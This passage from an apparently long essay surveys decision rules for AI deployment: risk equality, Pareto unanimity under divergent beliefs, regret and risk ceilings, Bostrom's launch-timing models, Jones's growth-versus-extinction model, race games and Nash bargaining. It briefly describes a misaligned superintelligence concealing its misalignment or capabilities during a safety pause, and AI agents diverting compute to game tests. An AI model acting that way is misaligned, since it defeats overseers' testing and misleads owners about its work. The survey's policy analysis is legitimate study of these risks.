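| A coin toss kills both or neither | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Someone who wants to share risk equally will reject the first hazard, while someone who most wants to avoid a double death will choose it. The same conflict arises whenever two people face independent risks, r₁ and r₂, with a fixed total. The chance that both die is r₁ × r₂, which is largest when the risks are equal, so making the risks more equal makes a double death more likely.

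Judging outcomes by their equality pushes further in the same direction, since the third hazard, a coin toss that kills both people or neither, never leaves one dead and the other alive. If each living person has a welfare level of 50 and each dead person 0, then under Fleurbaey's criterion with square roots the certain death of one person scores 12.5, the independent risks 18.75, and the coin toss 25. In a group of a hundred, the criterion ranks a 1% chance of killing everyone (49.5) above the certain death of one person (49.0).

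That is a bad result for a criterion meant to guide AI policy. It would rate a small risk of extinction as less serious than scattered accidents with the same expected number of deaths. Its defenders can add a separate loss for extinction, on the grounds that survivors of a lesser disaster can rebuild and have children. This seems like the right fix, although the reason for it has nothing to do with equality.

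### When both sides expect to win

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. Suppose two countries are deciding whether to race to build a powerful AI system. Each would gain 10 points by winning and lose 20 by losing, and each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Each therefore expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. Both want the race, so by the Pareto principle it is an improvement. Yet the total falls by 10 points whoever wins.

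Mongin (2015) objects to this kind of agreement in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. The Pareto principle treats people who agree for incompatible reasons the same as people who agree for the same reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning. At least one of them must be badly misjudging its chances.

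Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, separate tastes from beliefs by comparing two mathematically identical trades. In the first, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap and both are better off. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will pass $100 a barrel, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They bet a dollar each, and each expects to end up with about $1.33. An onlooker has no reason to dispute Alice's preference for apples, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, and after a year one of them will have lost their dollar.

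Overconfidence can also prevent good agreements. In the earlier example of two countries that value wealth at its square root, the winner gets 100 units and the loser 4. A country that puts its chance of winning at 80% would give up the contest only for a guaranteed 71 units or so. If both countries are that confident, they need about 141 units between them but have only 104, so no fixed division can satisfy both. Each would accept an even split if they thought their chances were equal.

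### Repairs to the Pareto principle

One fix is to respect unanimity only where people also agree on the relevant probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show that society can then combine people's welfare into a weighted sum and their probabilities into a weighted average. With equal weights, the average belief gives each country a 50% chance of winning the race. At those odds, each country's expected loss is 5 points, so society rejects the race.

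*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people can agree on a probability while each lacks information the others have. Suppose a model has exactly one of three flaws, A, B or C, and only B is dangerous. One tester has ruled out A and thinks B and C equally likely. Another has ruled out C and thinks A and B equally likely. Both put the danger at 50%. If release is worth 10 points without flaw B and −8 with it, both testers favour release, and the restricted principle requires society to follow them, even though their combined information shows that the flaw is B.

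No-betting Pareto dominance is a more permissive repair. An option passes if everyone it affects prefers it, and if they would all still prefer it under at least one shared belief. Nobody has to hold that belief. The race fails because no shared belief would make both countries prefer it. The first country gains only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds, and the second gains only if the first country's chance is below one-third.

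The test still allows people with different beliefs to share risks. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Agnes has an idea for a company and thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but she won't risk a million dollars of her own on it. Barry puts the chance at 30% and is willing to provide the money in return for half the profit. Barry gains on average if the chance is above about 18%, and Agnes gains if it is above zero, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

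*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) considers a stricter test, under which each person's actual beliefs must imply that everyone gains. Suppose the founder must also work sixteen hours a day for three years. An investor who gives the company a 30% chance may be glad to fund her and still think she is making a mistake. The deal passes the no-betting test but may fail the stricter one. The stricter test also requires a regulator to know what everyone believes, whereas the no-betting test, once everyone has agreed to a deal, requires it to know only how they value the outcomes. For example, the regulator could ask two racing developers for a single forecast under which both would gain.

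A technical weakness of the no-betting test is that two exchanges can each pass while their combined effect fails. Gayer and colleagues show that, under some conditions, people could reach any trade they all want through a series of steps that each pass the test. They also show that such a series can't turn a riskless position into a bet if each step only moves a fixed amount of wealth around. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the test may also be too narrow for people who don't assign precise probabilities.

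A more practical weakness is that the test can identify people who bet against each other but not people who share a mistaken belief. Suppose faster development would bring each of two countries 10 points unless it caused a catastrophe that cost each of them 1,000. If both estimate the risk at 0.1%, both expect to gain, and their shared forecast passes every test described here. If the real risk is 5%, each can expect to lose about 40 points. Shared mistakes may be the more dangerous kind for AI, since developers who doubt one another's chances of winning may still share an optimistic view of the technology.

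### Choosing without probabilities

Sometimes nobody has a well-supported estimate of the probability that a system is dangerous. Suppose the system is either safe or dangerous, and even cautious forms of release do some harm if it is dangerous. The table gives total welfare under each rule in each case. A rule's regret in a case is the gap between its total and the best total available in that case.

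| Deployment rule | If safe | If dangerous | Worst total | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold | 240 | 240 | 240 | 60 |
| Staged access | 270 | 235 | 235 | 30 |
| Release with levy | 275 | 230 | 230 | 25 |
| Open release | 300 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin over states, which picks the rule with the highest worst-case total. Here it picks Hold, however unlikely the dangerous case is, giving up 35 points in the safe case to avoid losing 10 in the dangerous one. Leonard Savage's alternative picks the rule with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the levy.

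Regret includes missed benefits, but this ranking too depends on which other rules are on the list. If open release is removed, staged access ranks first, with a largest regret of 5, compared with 10 for the levy and 35 for Hold.

A rough probability may be enough to avoid both rules. The levy has the highest expected total whenever the chance of danger is between about 10% and 50%. Two officials who put that chance at 15% and 40% could agree on the levy without settling their disagreement about the risk.

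Decision-makers can also split the population. Manski has shown that when a planner doesn't know which of two treatments is better, giving each to a certain share of people can minimise the maximum regret. Suppose an AI diagnostic system would either save 10 more patients in every hundred or lose 5 more. Giving it to everyone risks a regret of 5, and giving it to nobody risks 10. Giving it to a random two-thirds of patients limits the regret to about 3.3 in either case, and doctors can compare the two groups to learn which treatment works better. But splitting the population can't protect anyone from a catastrophe that spreads, because a system that can kill everyone is just as dangerous to the countries that don't release it.

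Like the hospital comparison, waiting can be valuable because it provides information before an irreversible step. In the earlier case where only open release is dangerous, if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, open release is worth 270 and the levy 275. The company could instead use the levy for the first tenth of the period while testers examine the system, then switch to open release if they find no danger and otherwise keep the levy. This plan is worth about 295 if the tests are perfect and about 283 if they miss half of all dangerous systems. It beats a permanent levy as long as the tests catch more than about 18% of dangerous systems and raise no false alarms.

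Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to government. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the expertise, legal powers and access to information they would need to regulate well later. This takes years, so governments can't wait to start until AI has transformed society. Winter and Bullock think almost any public spending on such preparation is justified, even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

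The argument for preparing is strong, and it doesn't depend on predicting which dangers will appear. The argument for avoiding regulation in the meantime is weaker, because companies keep releasing systems while governments prepare, and some releases can't be undone, such as the publication of a model's weights. Winter and Bullock reply in part that regulation is also hard to reverse, and that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

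They also rely on the long-run record of new technologies, which have usually done more good than harm. That record is less reassuring about extinction, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be around to record it.

### A ceiling on catastrophic risk

Some rankings compare options on catastrophic risk before anything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, used this approach to compare four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate each response on four dangers. One of these is lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

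| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In the first response, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Under light-touch regulation, companies make most of the decisions. MIRI's *Summary* describes this as close to the situation in April 2026. In the last, development stays slow because countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

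The halt is at least as safe as every alternative on all four dangers and safer on at least two. Anyone who accepts the ratings can therefore call it the safest response without deciding whether war is worse than misuse. By the same reasoning, the threat of sabotage is safer than the national project. Light-touch regulation can't be ranked against either of those two in this way, because it has a lower risk of war than both but a higher risk of misuse.

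If the comparison included benefits, the halt would no longer rank best on every criterion. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI among the halt's drawbacks, and fast economic gains among the advantages of light-touch regulation, but they don't weigh these against the dangers. They reject the other three responses because each appears to carry "an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm", and they don't say what probability would be acceptable.

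The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they seem to have given the halt low ratings on the assumption that it would hold. They acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement and might last for decades. Suppose a working halt carried a 2% risk and light-touch regulation 30%, and an attempt at a halt had an even chance of collapsing into light-touch regulation. The attempt would then carry a 16% risk. That is much safer than not trying, but it would exceed a 2% risk ceiling, which a working halt would just meet.

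A strict ceiling also excludes rules regardless of their benefits. With a ceiling of 2%, open release is permissible at a risk of 1.9% and forbidden at 2.1%, though its expected total differs by only 0.6 points between the two. If Hold were the only rule under the ceiling, forbidding open release at 2.1% would lower the expected total by almost 54 points, and the ceiling would still forbid it if the loss were many times larger. Always choosing the lowest-risk rule would be stricter still, and would mean choosing Hold over staged access even if Hold's risk were lower by only one in a billion.

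Winter and Bullock make a related objection to the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any risky activity until someone proves it safe. They argue that this ignores the harm regulation can do. For example, they think regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution. They add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so holding it back also carries a catastrophic risk. A fair ceiling would have to count that risk against Hold as well. MIRI can partly answer the objection, because people could still use narrow AI systems to work on medical problems under its long-term moratorium.

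The best argument for a ceiling is that it leaves companies less room to bias the calculation in their favour. At a 10% risk, open release has a lower expected total than the levy, but a company could reverse the result by exaggerating the benefits by 2%. That exaggeration would make no difference under a ceiling, but the company would still have a reason to understate the risk. A ceiling is therefore of little use without an independent estimate of the risk.

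MIRI wants governments to build the off switch even if they can't yet agree on a halt. Its critics Winter and Bullock also want governments to be able to act quickly, but they disagree with MIRI about a halt. MIRI considers a global halt the only sufficient response, while Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance in the near future.

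## Models of when to deploy superintelligence

A halt to AI development would delay any medical advances that superintelligence could bring, and some people alive now would die before the halt ended. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive now should want to wait. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but can expect to live only a few more months without it. A world without superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

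The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people. It also sets aside what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation or whether AI systems have moral status.

### The 97% calculation

In the simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

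(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. More generally, the condition is x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The 97% figure applies only to this model. In the model, nobody can launch later at a lower risk, and the 1,390th year of a life counts as much as the coming year. In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom has said he means to show only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

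The figure also depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be one in three, or two in three if life after the launch were also twice as good.

### Waiting for safety research

The next model allows a later launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it by a fixed proportion each year. Until the launch, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year (m₀ = 1/40). The expected remaining life from a launch at time t is

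E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The rate r measures how fast the risk falls. The best launch time is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative. The formula gives the following waits, in years.

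| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and research makes moderate progress. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying.

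If the initial risk of catastrophe is 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting 9.4 years raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910, although a fifth of the population dies in the meantime. By then, another year's delay would reduce the risk by only about two percentage points, too little to make up for the deaths during that year. The risk at launch is still 19%, far above what most people would accept for a new technology.

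Bostrom then adds three refinements, and the next table applies his formulas for them to the same case. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that the first row doesn't discount the future.

| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Value falls by 3% for each year of delay | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
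| Extra years add less and less value | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting the future lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far away, while the danger from a launch is immediate. But if life after the launch is much better than life before it, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

Making life after the launch better has a limited effect on the best wait, which in this case would still be about 3.6 years even if that life were infinitely good. People would then care only about their chance of reaching it, and for a few years safety research raises that chance by more than deaths during the wait lower it.

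The last refinement accounts for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. Bostrom uses the same mathematical form as Atkinson's formula, but applies it to a person's own years rather than to differences between people. He sets the curvature at 0.26, based on studies in health economics. This mild caution adds less than two years to the wait.

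### A short pause before full deployment

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom also splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until an AGI system is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and deployment at scale.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his model, very fast progress lasts for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress. Research then returns to roughly its Phase 1 pace for several years, and finally becomes very slow. Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. In many scenarios, it is also best to hurry through Phase 1 to reach the productive period sooner.

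This advice depends on the early burst of progress, which is plausible, but nobody can check it before such a system exists. Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its misalignment or its intelligence. If it does so during the pause, researchers may learn much less from it than Bostrom assumes.

Another version of the model includes safety tests. The initial risk could be any of seven levels between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at that point. Before the first test, the average estimate of the risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The decision-maker should therefore plan to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, instead of fixing a date in advance. As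 Bostrom says, testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

How long to pause also depends on changes in ordinary mortality. If near-AGI systems made war or engineered pandemics more likely, waiting would become more dangerous. Effective anti-ageing treatments would make waiting safer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a wait of 50 years could carry less risk of death than a wait of ten years at current mortality.

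Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should simply impose the best pause from his tables, because a pause could drive development into secret or military projects, become permanent, or come so early that people refuse another one later. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it would also be more likely to last too long.

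### Who should prefer an early launch

All these calculations use an average person, but people's interests differ. Suppose again that the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that all years count equally. The formula then gives a wait of about four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. The older person is unlikely to survive a long wait, while the younger one has time to let the risk fall.

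People with a poor quality of life also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, because they lose less if it fails and gain more if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. People who are more willing to risk years of their lives should also want it sooner. These conclusions consider only narrow self-interest, and people's stated preferences may differ because they disagree about the facts or care about others.

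Giving priority to the worse off therefore tends to shorten the wait. In a society of two equally large groups, one with ten years left and the other with 60, the best common wait is about 4.2 years if everyone's years count equally. It falls to about 2.4 years if the older group's years count double, and rises to about 6.8 years if the younger group's years count double.

Bostrom notes that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries, because the difference in life expectancy outweighs the difference in age. The poor thus have two reasons to prefer an early launch.

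It is less clear whether the old or the young are worse off. Bostrom considers four ways the length of a life could affect how fortunate someone is.

| People are worse off if they | Who gets extra weight | Effect of that weight |
|---|---|---|
| Have fewer years left | The old and the ill | Shorter wait |
| Have lived fewer years so far | The young | Longer wait |
| Will have a shorter life in total | Mostly older people in rich countries; unclear in poor ones | Shorter wait in rich countries |
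| May die before about 70 | The young | Much longer wait |

Counting the years people have left strengthens the case for an early launch, because the people with the least time get the most weight.

Counting the years people have already lived favours the young, who have more time to wait. This may not cancel the whole prioritarian case for haste, since some people are badly off for reasons other than age. Bostrom also rejects counting past years. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely because he has lived for less time.

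On the third reading, which counts the total length of a life, these two have equal claims, because each will die at 30 without the treatment. This seems to capture the appeal of favouring the young, which is that dying early is bad. But applying it to whole populations is complicated. In rich countries, if life expectancy continues to rise, the expected total is shortest for people aged around 80. People much older than that have already lived longer, and today's children can expect longer lives than people now in their forties. Most people are well below 80, so the young are generally better off. Their interests therefore get less weight, which shortens the delay before deployment. In poor countries, many children still die in infancy, so newborns have short expected lives too. Bostrom leaves open how these effects combine.

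An anti-ageing breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence could also divide people sharply. If it were 30 years away, those who would die before then would be much worse off than those who would live to benefit. Giving priority to the worse-off group would further shorten the wait before deploying superintelligence.

The fourth reading, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", points most strongly in the other direction. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but that living well beyond 70 adds little. Most of the 1,400 years then lose their value, although a better quality of life still matters. The young count as worse off because they may not reach 70, and an early launch increases that risk. People over 70 have little to lose from an early launch, so their interests give a prioritarian little reason to delay.

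Bostrom rejects the full cup as well. He suggests that long lives seem unattractive because old age now brings pain, loneliness and declining abilities, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that many old people value their time highly, but it doesn't show that they have as strong a claim to more time as a teenager. The "fair innings" view in medical ethics gives priority to people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan, without denying that later years are valuable. Bostrom distinguishes this view from the full cup in a footnote, and his evidence doesn't refute it.

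Caring about relatives changes the conclusions less than one might think, because a grandmother may accept a longer wait for her grandchildren's sake while they may accept a shorter one for hers. A prioritarian who gives the grandmother's interests extra weight also gives extra weight to her concern for the young, which lengthens the wait slightly.

### Owners, future generations and other omissions

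Bostrom limits his discussion of distribution to matters that depend directly on the launch date. He mentions that citizens of the leading country may benefit more than others, and that the people who launch the system may get disproportionate profits and glory, but he doesn't model either effect.

The omission matters because the danger falls on everyone even if the benefits don't. Suppose only a tenth of the population would get the 1,400 years and everyone else would still have 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. Yet any risk would make nine people in ten worse off. Their prospects would improve only if owners or governments shared the treatments.

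The other large omission is future generations. Extinction would prevent them from existing, but the person-affecting view gives this loss no weight. Bostrom cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays could in theory be best from an impersonal perspective if they lowered existential risk. He leaves a new analysis from that perspective for later.

Even limited concern for later generations makes a much longer wait acceptable. In the case with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

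Häggström objects that Bostrom considers existing people's welfare but neglects most of their preferences. People may, for example, want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström expects few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom's discussion of care for others doesn't answer this objection, because it covers only people alive now. Häggström also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent, which is a conspicuous omission given the comparison with surgery.

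In online discussion, Bostrom has answered that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct. He says it could be one part of a more complicated ethical position, and he thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He adds that governments already care much more about their living citizens than about people who might exist in the distant future. His critics reply that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

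Häggström thinks disclaimers of this kind let Bostrom encourage haste without taking responsibility for it, and he fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. The paper does say that its analysis supports no particular policy by itself. But its abstract opens by comparing superintelligence to necessary surgery and mentions the person-affecting view only later, so the worry about careless readers is reasonable.

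Another objection is to a footnote that lets the risk of extinction also represent the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most of us would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet for anyone who cares about future generations, the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replies that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would create very unequal outcomes, to which some egalitarians object. Both points could explain why the plan seems worse than the gamble, but neither shows that the gamble is acceptable.

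Critics also complain that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. He admits that progress in longevity medicine could postpone the best launch date considerably, but points out that it has been slow so far. Another worry is that a failed launch could leave people alive in permanent servitude. His formulas include no outcome worse than death, and adding one would lower the risk that people should accept.

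### Growth instead of longer lives

Superintelligence looks much less attractive if it mainly makes people richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version *The AI Dilemma*, Jones 2024) studies a utilitarian planner who decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. The planner adds up the welfare of a constant population that continues forever, so future people count.

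Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. The planner should continue until

u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ

where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra welfare from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is now about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% risk of extinction, the planner stops when this value reaches 10.

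How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Yearly risk | Years of use | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, and with γ at 1, the difference between 1% and 2% changes the answer completely. With γ at 2 or more, the planner is cautious because welfare has an upper limit. If γ is 2, present consumption gives a welfare of 6 and infinite consumption would give only 7. The planner would therefore accept a one-time risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%, even for infinite consumption.

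Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, large existential risks can become acceptable even with a high γ, because the planner is then weighing lives saved against lives lost. This helps explain why Bostrom's figures are so high. The different ethical starting points matter less here than one might expect. Jones's model counts future people, but they gain from growth as well as lose from extinction, so population size and the discount rate cancel out of his simple rule.

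Jones also finds that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone with half the average American consumption would want to use the AI for about 11 years and accept a total risk of 11%, while someone with twice the average would want to stop at once. A planner who considers only average consumption overlooks this conflict.

Pausing has no benefit in Jones's simple model, because the yearly risk never falls. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to let safety improve during a pause. A correction added to the post in August 2025 fixed an error that had made the original code miss some of the best options. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases.

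In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) examine what happens if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. Their best case is a fully automated economy run by an AI whose goals match human flourishing. In the bad cases, a misaligned AI causes extinction, immediately or later. They compare these futures by total human welfare, as judged by a benevolent planner.

Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build the AI if some risk remained. As in Jones's model, this preference depends on the upper limit on welfare. Without a limit, the gains from enormous growth could outweigh the risk, though the planner would still pay a lot to reduce it. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. That conclusion depends less on the limit than their case for not building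 the AI does, because a planner who wants to build it would still benefit from a lower risk.

### Private choices against a planner's

No planner sets the actual launch date, and private companies can choose differently from a planner even if both agree about the risks. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models investment in AI capacity. In the model, firms use AI agents that divert some computing power to tasks their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more computing power the agents divert, the greater the chance of an economic loss that hits everyone. Each owner treats that chance as fixed, because one firm's investment barely affects it.

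The planner in this model gives weight to human welfare but not to the agents' own rewards. In an economy with one sector, the planner can, under certain conditions, raise welfare by slightly cutting everyone's AI capacity. But with two sectors, private firms may invest too little in one of them. In Pinter's example, using more AI to make consumer devices makes software relatively scarce and expensive, which encourages AI agents in software firms to do more useful work. This result disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other. The case for slowing private investment therefore depends on the structure of the economy as well as on how dangerous AI is.

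In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare, but only in some circumstances.

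Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a bigger catastrophe needn't make racers more careful. Suppose that in a two-player race, the first launch has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 300. Otherwise, the player that launched gets 100 and the other gets nothing. A player that launches first expects −100. If it waits and its rival launches, it expects −150, so it launches. If each player would lose 3,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −1,450 and −1,500, and launching is still better by 50. The shared danger doesn't affect the choice because the player faces the same risk whoever launches.

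A planner who adds the two payoffs together would prefer that neither player launched. Tan finds that even players who take account of their own losses launch too early, because each ignores the harm to the other. The planner counts only the two players' losses, and including the public's would widen the gap between private and social choices.

The result depends on the assumption that a rival will launch if the player waits. If waiting gave the rival some reason to wait too, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. In the example, a player who expects neither side to gain or lose anything if both wait should wait if the chance that the rival will too is above one in three. If the catastrophe means a loss of 3,000, a chance of about one in 30 is enough. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to cooperate before a race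 begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making players legally liable for unsafe launches or by sharing the winner's prize. In the example, if the players agreed to split the 100 equally, neither would gain by launching first. Liability can discourage a launch, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

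## Bargaining and voting

The affected groups could also choose a deployment rule themselves, by negotiating or voting. Nobody would then have to pick a value of g or decide whose complaint is strongest. But the result often depends on the rules of the negotiation or vote.

### Two solutions to a bargaining problem

In a bargaining problem, several parties choose from a list of options, and each gets their disagreement point if they fail to agree. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for the deal they should reach. If dᵢ is person i's disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of everyone's gains:

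(w₁ − d₁) × (w₂ − d₂) × … × (wₙ − dₙ)

Only options that leave nobody below their disagreement point are eligible. When the parties can also agree on lotteries, this is the only formula that meets four conditions: it wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions alike, doesn't depend on the scale used for each person's welfare, and doesn't change when an option that nobody chose drops off the list. (Regret fails the last condition.)

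The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain. It comes from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), which proves that, under plausible assumptions about how people bargain, they must be comparing one another's welfare.

If Hold is the disagreement point, neither solution can select a release rule, even if lotteries over the four rules are allowed. The workers never do better than under Hold and do worse under the levy and open release, so they would veto any lottery that gave either of those a chance. The only lotteries left are between Hold and staged access, and the excluded would veto any that gave staged access a chance. Without the restriction to harmless options, open release would look excellent, because its product of gains is 20 × (−20) × (−2) × 10 × 52 = 416,000, which is positive only because the two minus signs cancel.

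With the unregulated race as the disagreement point, all three release rules are eligible.

| Deployment rule | Product of gains | Smallest gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staged access | 64,680 | 6 (ill) |
| Release with levy | 126,720 | 5 (owners) |
| Open release | 151,200 | 2 (workers) |

Nash's solution is open release and the egalitarian solution is staged access. The levy comes second on both measures.

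The product depends on proportional changes in people's gains. Moving from the levy to open release multiplies the owners' gain by 8.4 and divides the workers' gain by 8, so these two changes almost cancel out. Open release has the higher product because the increases in the gains of the ill and the users outweigh the halving of the excluded's gain. But this result depends on forecasting the race more precisely than anyone can. If the race left the workers at 29 instead of 28, their gain from open release would drop from 2 to 1, and the levy would win by 118,800 to 75,600.

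The egalitarian solution ranks staged access above the levy because the owners, the best-off group, gain only 5 under the levy. Despite its name, it equalises gains without accounting for how well off people were to begin with. Nash's formula also leaves this out, so a prioritarian has reason to object to both.

The Nash and egalitarian solutions differ in how much comparison between people they require. Multiplying all the owners' numbers by ten, including their disagreement point, makes every product ten times as large, so Nash's ranking stays the same. Rescaling one group's numbers can change the egalitarian choice. If a point on the owners' scale were worth two of anyone else's, the levy's smallest gain would rise to 9 and the egalitarian solution would choose the levy. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes this as a basic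 split in bargaining theory between treating utilities as numbers with no concrete meaning and treating them as something real, such as willingness to pay.

Instead of using either formula, an arbitrator who can compare people's levels could apply the Suppes-Sen test to their gains over the disagreement point. *Fair Bargains* suggests this but warns that it ranks few options. With the race as the disagreement point, the test ranks both staged access and open release above Hold, but it ranks no other pair of the four rules.

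*The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves versions of the claim that Nash's formula is a compromise between the largest total gain and the most equal gains, with a bias towards the total. That fits the result here, since open release has the largest total. *The Nash bargaining solution* adds that the bias can be towards equal gains in some problems.

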